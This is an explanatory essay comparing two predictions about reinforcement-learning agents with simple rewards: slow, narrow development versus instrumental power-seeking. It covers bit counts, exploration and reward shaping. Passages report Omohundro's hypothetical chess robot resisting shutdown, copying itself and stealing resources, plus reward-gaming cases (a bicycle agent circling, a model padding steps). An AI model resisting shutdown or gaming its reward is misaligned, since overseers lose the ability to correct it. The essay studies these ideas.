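# Do simple objectives produce narrow, slow-developing agents or broadly dangerous ones?

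## Two predictions about agents with simple objectives

Reinforcement learning builds a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it scores higher next time. The score can be very simple, such as 1 point for winning a game and 0 for everything else. Simple scores have led researchers to two different predictions. One is that such a score gives the program so little information that it develops slowly and becomes good at only one thing. The other is that the simplicity of the objective hardly matters, because a capable enough program with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and gain power.

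### Agents, rewards and policies

The program that acts is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent. By convention, a robot's environment usually includes its own battery and arms. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

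Training aims to find a policy that maximises, on average, the total reward over a whole run, or episode. This total is r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r₁ is the first reward and r_T the last. If a task has no natural end, designers usually maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … instead, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the agent has to look.

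A robot that collects empty drink cans in an office earns a reward of 1 for each can and loses 3 if its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. At any moment it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go and recharge. Recharging earns nothing, so a policy that maximised only the next reward would never choose it. A policy that maximises the total reward will usually recharge when the battery runs low, because a charged robot finds more cans. Recharging is worth doing only as a means to other rewards, and the argument about power is the same reasoning on a larger scale.

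Many of today's most capable agents are language models, which learn in two stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released language models, named one form of the second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the reward is 10 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A second term in the objective penalises the model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The *Tulu 3* team used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions that a program could check. However long the model's working,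 the checker's result shows only whether the answer is right, not which step went wrong.

### Slow and narrow, or hungry for power

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, stated the slow-and-narrow prediction most fully in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He argues that reinforcement learning is slow because a model learns little from it per unit of computing. A language model may write tens of thousands of words before it receives a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining gives it something to learn from at every word.

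Ord's case for narrowness is partly historical. The AI company DeepMind trained agents on Atari video games, hoping that skill at one game would carry over to others, but training on one usually interfered with learning another. Its Go agent was superhuman at Go but, in Ord's comparison, could not play tic-tac-toe against a child. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, such as Ming dynasty politics, so a model that improved on one subject tended to improve on untested ones too. Ord expects less of this spillover as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

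Ord predicts narrow agents rather than weak ones. On this account, reinforcement learning is very good at pushing a single skill past the human range, but it provides too little information to develop broad ability. Ord also grants that some bits of information may be far more valuable than others, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant and the exact wording of a stranger's hasty comment is not. Others have found the argument hard to reconcile with events. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, describes how someone who first agreed with Ord changed their mind when they could not explain why reinforcement learning kept succeeding.

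The power-seeking prediction is older. Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 workshop talk, that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. He predicted that it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources, because a robot that is switched off can't play chess, and one with more energy, matter and time can play more chess or play it better. The argument doesn't depend on the robot's particular goal, as Omohundro stressed.

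Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis allows for an extremely intelligent agent whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, compute digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. He adds that such goals would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include survival and keeping one's final goals unchanged. In *Will artificial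 agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney observes that most of the aims on such lists can be classed as power, the ability to achieve one's goals whatever they are.

### Five meanings of "simple"

In ordinary speech, the word "simple" covers at least five different properties of an objective, so winning at Go and making paperclips have less in common than calling them both simple suggests.

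One is whether the reward is a single number or several. *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues, hypothesises that maximising reward could give rise to all the abilities of intelligence. It assumes a single number and points out that this number can combine several objectives with different weights. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), disputes that one number is the better general choice. A single number can have a complicated standard behind it. With the rubric rewards that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, a language model judges an answer against a list of explicit criteria, and a formula combines the judgments into one score. A forty-item rubric for medical advice would be simple only in that it produces one number. A reward with several numbers can also be easy to describe, such as one that scores a delivery robot separately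 on speed and energy use.

Rewards also differ in how often they are nonzero. If an agent has to get out of a maze, its designers can give it 1 point when it escapes and nothing before, which is a sparse reward, or subtract 1 point for every step it spends inside, which is a dense one. The task is the same in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a roughly similar experiment on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, small by current standards, which learned to answer questions using a search tool. One version of the reward gave credit only for an answer that matched the reference exactly, and two others gave partial credit for overlapping words. Training raised the average share of exact matches on seven tests from about 9% to between 27% and 31%. The exact-match reward came last in each of three repetitions, even when performance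 was measured by exact matches. The experiment used one small model and one set of training questions, so it is thin evidence about larger systems, but it does vary the density of the reward while keeping the task the same.

An objective can also be simple in the sense that its description is short. Winning at Go takes a few words to state (the rules take another page or so), and the reward is sparse. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, received 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. "As many paperclips as possible" is just as short, but a reward of 1 per paperclip would be dense for any agent that had a working factory. A short description also doesn't make an objective easy to achieve, since Go is hard to play well.

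The power-seeking argument depends mostly on the goal's scope, meaning how much of the world and how much of the future it covers. A game of Go is over in a few hours, and nothing off the board affects who has won. Bostrom's paperclip goal covers every paperclip the agent could ever bring about, anywhere it could reach, and no number of paperclips completes it. People can disagree about scope without noticing, because a phrase like "win at chess" can describe goals of different scope. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so the program could not pursue it by acting on the outside world, however much computing power it had. That seems right for a program whose goal is to reach checkmate from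 the present position. It does not answer Omohundro if a robot's goal is to keep winning games of chess in the physical world, where someone can unplug it.

Finally, an agent trained on a simple reward may end up with a goal that differs from that reward. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann say that a policy has a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it always made sense to collect every key. When the experimenters then supplied more keys than boxes, the agent went on competently collecting keys it had no use for. This behaviour was about as simple as the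 reward, but it was directed at collecting keys rather than opening boxes.

### A building with one reward

We can put numbers on both predictions with a small invented example. An agent starts at the entrance of a building and follows a corridor that forks left and right. Each branch forks again, and so on, until the agent has passed 20 junctions and reaches a room. Every sequence of turns leads to a different room, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rooms. One room gives a reward of 1, and the other rooms and the corridors give 0. The episode ends when the agent reaches a room, and the next one begins at the entrance with the reward in the same place.

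There is also an off switch at the entrance. If somebody presses it before the agent sets out, the agent enters no room and collects nothing.

This objective is a single number, extremely sparse, short to describe, and limited to one walk through one building. The reward does not determine which goal an agent would acquire by training there.

### What each prediction needs

The slow-and-narrow prediction holds only if the reward is the agent's main source of information. An agent with a floor plan, or long experience of similar buildings, would already know something useful, and a pretrained language model is closer to that agent than to a blank one. Success must also be rare at first, with no easier tasks or partial credit to provide more frequent rewards. Narrowness further requires that the agent can master the task with skills that are of little use elsewhere, which is plausible for a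 fixed maze but much less so for running a company.

The power-seeking prediction requires an agent that can foresee the consequences of its actions, including the consequence of being switched off. The agent's final goal must also extend some way into the future, as Bostrom assumes in his argument for self-preservation. Power must be available in the agent's situation and worth what the agent must give up to get it, and training must have produced such a goal.

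Even then the conclusion is only that the agent has a reason to seek power. Tarsney says the argument needs two more premises to reach catastrophe: that developers can hardly be confident they have removed the tendency before deployment, and that an agent with superhuman abilities that valued power would endanger humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that an agent that tends to avoid shutdown across a wide range of situations might not do so in the particular situations where its acts would be catastrophic. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the leading informal defence of instrumental convergence nor a family of theorems establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument.

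The two predictions could both be true or both be false, because one is about how an agent acquires its abilities and the other is about what a capable agent would do with them. They conflict when someone uses the first as reassurance about the second, arguing that an agent with such a simple objective will never become capable enough to worry about. That argument holds only if the agent's abilities have to come from its objective. A language model can acquire most of its abilities from pretraining and receive a simple objective afterwards, from a pass-or-fail reward or a single sentence from a user.

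## How much a reward tells a learner

Ord uses information theory, which measures information in bits, to argue that learning from a pass or a fail must be slow. The answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as which way a coin landed, provides one bit. Finding one option among eight equally likely ones takes three bits, because three questions that each halve the options narrow eight to one. More generally, someone who gave an event a probability of p gains −log₂(p) bits on learning that it happened, so surprising news carries more information than expected news.

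### Seeing the answer or only hearing "wrong"

A learner's pass rate, p, is the probability that its current policy gets a task right in one attempt. If a teacher shows the learner the right answer, it gains −log₂(p) bits. Learning from correct answers is called supervised learning. Pretraining is an example, with the actual next piece of text as the answer.

Suppose the learner instead makes an attempt and finds out only whether it passed. It gains −log₂(p) bits if it passes, which happens with probability p, and −log₂(1 − p) bits if it fails. On average that comes to

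H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This average is the entropy of the outcome. It peaks at 1 bit when passing and failing are equally likely, and falls towards 0 as either becomes nearly certain.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 | 0.0015 |
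| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |

At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, one look at the answer is worth about as much as 92,000 attempts.

In the building with 20 junctions and one rewarded room out of 1,048,576, telling the agent the route would give it 20 bits, one for each junction. One random walk gives it about 0.00002 bits on average, because a yes-or-no result provides a full bit only when both answers are equally likely, and each walk tests a single room that is almost always the wrong one. If the agent could ask whether the reward was in the left half of the building, and keep halving what remained, it would find the room in 20 questions. Testing one room per walk, it would need about 524,000 walks on average, even if it never tried the same room twice.

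Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared these two formulas in an essay on the efficiency of reinforcement learning. Readers pointed out in the podcast's comments that they aren't quite comparable, because the first is the gain from one particular answer and the second is an average over outcomes. Seeing the right answer must give at least as much information as a pass or fail, since anyone who sees it also knows whether their own answer was right, but the formulas imply that it gives less whenever p is above 1/2. One commenter worked out a fairer comparison for a learner that gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Averaged over which answer is correct, seeing it gives 1.49 bits, and trying one and learning whether it is right gives 0.91. For hard tasks the correction changes little. In the building, where every room is equally likely at first, both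 ways of counting give 20 bits for the route.

### What each bit costs

Patel reads the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing that went into it, as implying that every tenfold rise in pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would take as much as going from 1 in 10 to near certainty. A learner that began in the table's bottom row would then use four fifths of its computing at pass rates below 1 in 10, where an attempt yields less than half a bit.

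Several Dwarkesh Podcast commenters disputed the scaling step. They said the error rate, rather than the pass rate, roughly follows a power law, so going from 90% to 99% takes about as much computing as going from 0 to 90%. One added that nobody really knows how reinforcement learning scales with computing, but still agreed that on hard tasks the pass rate is tiny for most of training. Using a power law for the error rate also means that more of the training happens at high pass rates, where entropy is low again. At a pass rate of 99%, an attempt provides 0.08 bits, the same as at 1%.

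Patel's argument is strong for a learner whose pass rate starts near zero, but he grants that it is much weaker otherwise. Pretraining and letting a model think for longer both raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins. Designers can also order tasks from easy to hard, or have an agent play against copies of itself, which keeps its chance of winning near one half.

Attempts also differ in how much computing they take, which Ord estimated in his October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. With about 100,000 tokens to choose from, the next one can carry at most about 16 bits. Once a model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits are left to learn, and Ord estimates about 3 for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard reasoning problem took more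 than 10,000 tokens, so the model received less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, such as software engineering, he guessed at a million tokens per attempt, or less than 1 bit per million. He estimated that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computing than pretraining. He expected the gap to grow as tasks got longer, since a model that learned to run month-long projects from their outcomes would get one bit a month.

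Ord checked his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4, which he assumed had about 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and 10¹³ tokens of training text. If each parameter can hold 30 bits, the network could store about 3 bits per token. But Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small language model to memorise random text and found that it held only about 4 bits per parameter. At that density, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.4 bits per token. This shrinks the gap between what the two kinds of training can put into a model by nearly a factor of ten, but the ratio is still in the thousands.

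### Noise

Scarce information is one problem, and chance is another. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients. The network first produces an episode by sampling actions from its policy. For each action, the training algorithm works out which small change to the parameters would make that action more likely. It then adds these changes together and multiplies the sum by the advantage A, which measures how much better than usual the episode went:

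change in parameters ∝ A × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. A common choice of A is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of a group of attempts at the same question. If one of eight attempts passes, A is 7/8 for that attempt and −1/8 for each of the others. If all eight fail, A is 0 for each, and the reward doesn't change the parameters.

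The same A multiplies the update for every action in the episode. In the building, a walk with 19 correct turns and one wrong one makes all 20 turns less likely. A language model that rambles and then happens to reach the right answer becomes more likely to ramble. These mistakes eventually cancel out, because useful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures, but that takes many episodes.

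*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a task with n steps. Each step succeeds independently with probability q, and the agent earns a reward only if all of them succeed. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average update divided by the update's standard deviation, or how much it typically varies. As n grows, this ratio shrinks in proportion to q^(n/2).

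If A is just the reward, updates are zero except after a success, which happens with probability qⁿ, the pass rate p. The average update is therefore proportional to p and its standard deviation roughly proportional to √p, so the ratio of the average to the standard deviation scales roughly as √p. Averaging over m episodes multiplies this ratio by √m, so the number of episodes the learner needs grows as 1/p. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 10 steps in about 35% of attempts, but 100 steps in only about 1 attempt in 38,000. For a random walker in the building, q is 1/2 and n is 20, so the ratio is on the order of 1 in 1,000.

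Scoring partial progress recovers most of this. A can reflect the fraction of steps that succeeded, still as one number for the whole episode. Fu and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the ratio then falls only as 1/√n. Rewarding each step separately for its own progress is better. The ratio then holds steady as n grows if every step depends on the one before, and improves as √n if the steps are independent. If a chime sounded in the building after every correct turn, an agent that remembered what it heard would need about 11 walks on average, because it would guess wrong at about half the junctions and each wrong guess would add one walk.

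The same team tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using synthetic maths problems in which n is the length of the shortest chain of reasoning from the given facts to the answer. Success rates after equal amounts of training were:

| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Progress, one score per attempt | 76% | 33% | 9% |
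| Progress, scored for each segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Whether each segment is logically consistent | 33% | 8% | 8% |

Rewarding the final answer alone worked well enough on the shortest problems, but only segment-by-segment scoring produced much improvement on the longest. The reward in the last row was also dense, but it did worse than the final answer alone at every length, presumably because an argument can be consistent without getting any closer to the answer.

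These progress scores require extra information. Fu and colleagues took it from worked solutions, which they broke into intermediate results, and had a second language model check how many of those results an attempt had reached. They chose problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts at 8,000 tokens each, then trained it with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Its pass rate at that limit was zero, so a reward for the final answer alone would have produced no updates. Training with the progress scores still improved the model's results when it later had 16,000 tokens to work with.

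### Testing the bit count

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the best-known version of the bit count for language models, putting policy-gradient learning at roughly one bit per episode. In the update formula, the directions ∇ log π depend only on what the network did. The reward enters only through A, so an update can't carry more information about what the grader rewards than A does. Training on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each would then supply at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 5.3 million episodes, which by this count comes to about two thirds of a megabyte.

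A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, describes a toy test in which a small network had to learn one fixed number between 1 and N. When the experimenter showed it the number, it needed 2 episodes whatever N was. When told only whether its guess was right or wrong, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. The gap at N = 100 is about 65 to 1. It would be about 7 to 1 if each episode gave a full bit of information, and 82 to 1 if each gave H(p) bits at the starting pass rate of 1/100, so the result fits the entropy formula better. When rewarded for getting closer to the number, the network needed 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and never finished at the larger sizes. In an attempt to repeat the test on a language model, only 3 of 120 runs trained successfully.

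Most of the evidence from language models is indirect. If training supplies so few bits, a model should need very few adjustable parameters to absorb them. Thinking Machines Lab froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the frozen ones. The smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters, learned maths by reinforcement learning as well as the model did when all its parameters were trained. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised training of the same 13 parameters on worked solutions reached only 83%. Their explanation is that a worked solution mixes useful steps with incidental wording and the learner has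 to absorb both, while a reward carries little information but nearly all of it is relevant.

It is tempting to conclude that the number of bits decides how large an adapter has to be, and a Stanford student project from 2026 suggests that it doesn't. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, compared a reward for the final answer, a reward for each reasoning step and a reward for each token. The smallest adapter matched full training in all three cases. Gernitis reads this as a sign that the base model could already do the maths and needed only a nudge. The runs were short, at 1,600 attempts each, so even the densest reward may not have filled the smallest adapter. Still, the result means that success with a tiny adapter is weak evidence for any particular count of bits. (The step-by-step reward also failed in its own way. The model learned to write more and more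 steps until it ran out of space before answering, and its accuracy fell to zero.)

Tan and colleagues measured stored information directly. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, and both reached about 94% accuracy or a little more. Supervised learning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. They then planted secrets in a different task, such as a random two-digit code that the model could not work out from the question. Supervised learning stored 92% of the information in these codes, while reinforcement learning stored none because the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly. For a code that appeared 64 times in the training data, the model made 1,536 attempts and got it right at most 10 times.

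The addition result also shows that the one-bit ceiling limits what a learner can find out about the grader, but not how much of its own output an update can reinforce. The model already got 77% of the sums right, so its attempts usually contained the correct answer, and rewarding an attempt reinforces all of it. A pass-or-fail reward is therefore a reasonable way to strengthen something a model often produces, but a very poor way to teach it something it would almost never produce.

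### What the count leaves out

Ord presented his figures as upper limits, since a learner may take in less than the maximum from either kind of training. A graded score can carry more than one bit, although he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also granted that some bits are worth more than others. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example from the decision theorist Ronald Howard. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning of either gives the same number of bits, though the first matters far more. Patel accepts that bits from rewards may be unusually valuable, but replies that a learner with a low pass rate gets hardly any of them.

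A more basic problem is that the calculation counts only the reward and ignores everything else the agent observes. Lu and colleagues treat the environment as unknown and measure how much the agent could learn about it from its whole history of actions and observations. The reward is one thing the agent can compute from that history. If a sign at the entrance to the building gave the number of the rewarded room, reading it would give the agent 20 bits of information before it had earned any reward.

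Whether an agent uses such information depends on its design. DQN, the program that DeepMind trained on Atari games, received video images full of information about how each game worked, but it learned mainly what helped it estimate the value of each joystick move. Policy-gradient training has a similar limit. When a language model's program crashes, the error message may identify the faulty line, and the model can use that in the same attempt, but the grader contributes only a "fail" to the training update. Thinking Machines Lab limits its one-bit claim to policy gradients for this reason, and notes that an agent that also learned to predict its observations might get much more from each episode.

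Discarding information can be sensible, since a full description of any realistic environment would take more bits than an agent could ever store. Lu and colleagues suggest that designers choose a learning target, something that takes few bits to learn and is enough to act well on. In the building that would be the route, at 20 bits, and not the colour of every carpet. They prove a limit on how much reward an agent gives up while it learns:

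total shortfall ≤ √(I × G) + the shortfall that remains once it knows the target

I is the number of bits needed to identify the target. G is the sum, over all steps, of the squared reward the agent expects to lose divided by the information it gains. The bound assumes the agent doesn't forget what it has learned about the target. The bound has no term for bits per reward, so a sparse reward doesn't have to slow learning if the agent can get the same information from other observations.

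People seem to learn largely by observing. A founder whose company fails has learned a great deal, as Patel says, and very little of it came from the single fact of failure. Some game-playing programs also learn far more from a game than its result. The network in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to its Go program AlphaGo, learned from whether it won or lost each game, but it also learned to imitate the move probabilities that its own search had calculated. A Dwarkesh Podcast commenter, who attributed this method to AlphaGo itself, estimated that it yields hundreds of bits per game.

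## Finding rare rewards, and the drives added to help

When the pass rate starts near zero, the agent has to find the reward before it can learn from it. Researchers call this search exploration. The remedies for slow exploration matter to both predictions because several of them give the agent something else to maximise.

### The combination lock

The textbook case of hard exploration is a combination lock, a row of n positions with two buttons at each. One button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward lies past the last position. An agent that presses buttons at random needs n correct presses in a row, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 presses on average. That is 2,046 presses for 10 positions, about 2.1 million for 20 and about 2.1 billion for 30.

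Many learning algorithms start out no better than this. DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, picks a random action some of the time and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Until it has received a reward, its estimates don't help it choose the right button.

An agent that remembered the result of each press would open the lock quickly. It could tell at once when a press was wrong, so it would never have to repeat a mistake, and with 20 positions it would need about 125 presses on average, including the walk back after each mistake. The number of presses grows exponentially when the agent searches at random, and sparse reward alone doesn't cause that growth.

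The building with 20 junctions is harder. A wrong turn there just leads to more corridor, so notes only keep the agent from entering the same room twice, which halves the average number of walks. Clever exploration helps a great deal if the environment shows some sign of progress before the reward, but otherwise very little.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Most of the research on this problem has used one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player earns the first points by reaching a key in the opening room, which takes a long series of climbs and jumps, most of them fatal if mistimed. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists a score of 0 for DQN, 0 for random play and 4,367 for a human. On Breakout, where points come every few seconds, DQN scored 304 and the human 28.

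An agent can get part of the way just by playing a lot. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, so standard algorithms could reach about 2,500 points. But *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) notes that such algorithms had got no further with as many as 22 billion frames, more than 11 years of continuous play.

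The first big improvement came from paying the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The simplest version counts how often the agent has been in each situation and adds a bonus that shrinks with the count. On a video game this fails, because almost no screen ever appears twice in exactly the same form. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round the problem with a pseudo-count. They trained a simple model to estimate how probable each screen was. If ρ is a screen's probability before the model learns from it and ρ′ is the probability just afterwards, the pseudo-count is

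N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing a screen once raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.02, N is about 1, and the screen is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, N is about 99. The bonus was 0.05/√N, with a small constant added to N so that a brand-new screen didn't produce an infinite bonus. Within 50 million frames the agent could find its way through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

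Random network distillation, a method from Burda and colleagues, uses two neural networks to measure how familiar a screen is. One has random parameters that never change, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. Its error is larger on new screens than on familiar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. After about 2 billion frames, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The best run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

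The bonus worked less well where the agent had to plan. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the exit lies behind two of the doors. To leave, the agent has to save keys for those two doors instead of opening others that would earn it points immediately. The agent rarely did this, because the novelty bonus for saving a key was too small to make up for the points the agent gave up.

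Some of the apparent progress also had little to do with the bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) paired several bonuses with the same stronger learning algorithm, and the 2016 pseudo-counts did as well as newer methods, scoring around 5,000 points after 200 million frames.

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected agents were losing track of promising places. Suppose an agent gets halfway through a maze to the west and then wanders into one to the east. By the time it has explored the eastern maze, the agent may have forgotten the western route, and it has already used up the bonus along the part it explored. Random actions make it hard to return even to a place the agent remembers. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal slip, the agent will complete a 300-step route only about 5% of the time.

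Their program, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the distinct situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that exact moment as if loading a saved game, tries random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. This finds high-scoring sequences of moves, but not a policy that would still work if the game went slightly differently. So a second phase trains a neural network to finish from near the end of a successful sequence, then from earlier and earlier points.

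In *First return, then explore* (2020), the same team reported an average score of 43,791. When they specified which features mattered during the search (the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys), the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. They also tested a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and an agent with a count-based bonus each went a billion frames without earning a reward. Go-Explore found successful sequences quickly, and the policies trained on them succeeded 99% of the time.

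### Exploration in 2025 and 2026

Sparse rewards are still hard for agents that learn from scratch. Sullivan (2025) concludes in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains* that policy gradients alone are not enough for such tasks, and recommends a curriculum that breaks the tasks into learnable parts. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) tests its method on small grid worlds where random exploration would probably never produce a reward, such as one where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door.

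Two Google researchers, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), report the highest score without game-specific hints in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Their search runs many copies of the game at once, and each copy mostly repeats one random action for a few steps at a time. When the explorer in one copy dies, that copy restarts from the living copy with the most points or, if several are tied, from the one in the least familiar position. A network then learns from the best sequences, as in Go-Explore. The resulting policies averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall!, a game with even sparser rewards on which random network distillation had scored −3. The search failed when they removed the preference for unfamiliar positions. They still call efficient autonomous exploration a major unsolved problem.

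| Method | Average score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 0 |
| PPO, no bonus (2018) | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) | 196,312 |
| Go-Explore with game-specific features (2020) | 1,731,645 |

The last three rows all depend on restoring the game to an earlier moment, which is easy in a simulator, usually impractical for a physical robot, and even less practical for a company. For an agent that can't reload, the prediction of slow development holds up well if the agent starts with no knowledge and its designers add nothing to the sparse reward, though they usually do add something.

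### Shaping the reward

The most direct addition is a reward for progress, which researchers call reward shaping, but it is easy to get wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. They did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, earning the reward each time it moved toward the goal.

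Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which shaping rewards are safe from this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each situation that expresses how promising it is. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode these extra rewards cancel. Each potential that the agent gains on arriving somewhere, it loses again on leaving, and if the potential is zero at the end, the discounted total is always −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Every policy receives the same amount, so shaping can't change which policy is best. A bicycle that rides in a circle comes back to the same potential and gains nothing by it.

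They also proved that if a shaping reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward added is suboptimal for the task itself. A designer who knows the environment well might still be able to use another form safely.

In the building, Φ could be the number of correct turns so far, falling to zero when the agent makes a wrong turn or the episode ends. With γ equal to 1, an agent that made 12 correct turns and then a wrong one would earn 1 point for each correct turn and then lose all 12. An algorithm that estimates the value of each situation can learn from those points. Shaping doesn't help the simple policy-gradient update, which uses only the episode's total, because it adds the same amount to every total. The designer also has to know the route already to compute Φ.

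A frequent reward doesn't help an agent learn a task if it rewards something other than progress. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained five kinds of network on a grid with an invisible path, where any step off the path sent the agent back to the start. With a reward only for finishing, the agents succeeded in 14% to 20% of attempts. Adding a small reward for each step of progress raised the success rate to between 26% and 75%. With a reward designed to be equally frequent, but given for re-entering squares the agent already knew, the success rate was only 2% to 7%.

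The same experiment included a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The best policy never leaves the path, so the penalty didn't change which policy was best, but it cut the success rate to zero for every network. The agents could find the path only by making mistakes, and the penalty led them to avoid mistakes. Adding either of two novelty bonuses raised the success rate to between 13% and 59%. Ordinary algorithms have a similar problem in Pitfall!, where many actions lose a few points. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the agents learn to stand still or shuffle back and forth near the start.

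### Learning from the wrong destination

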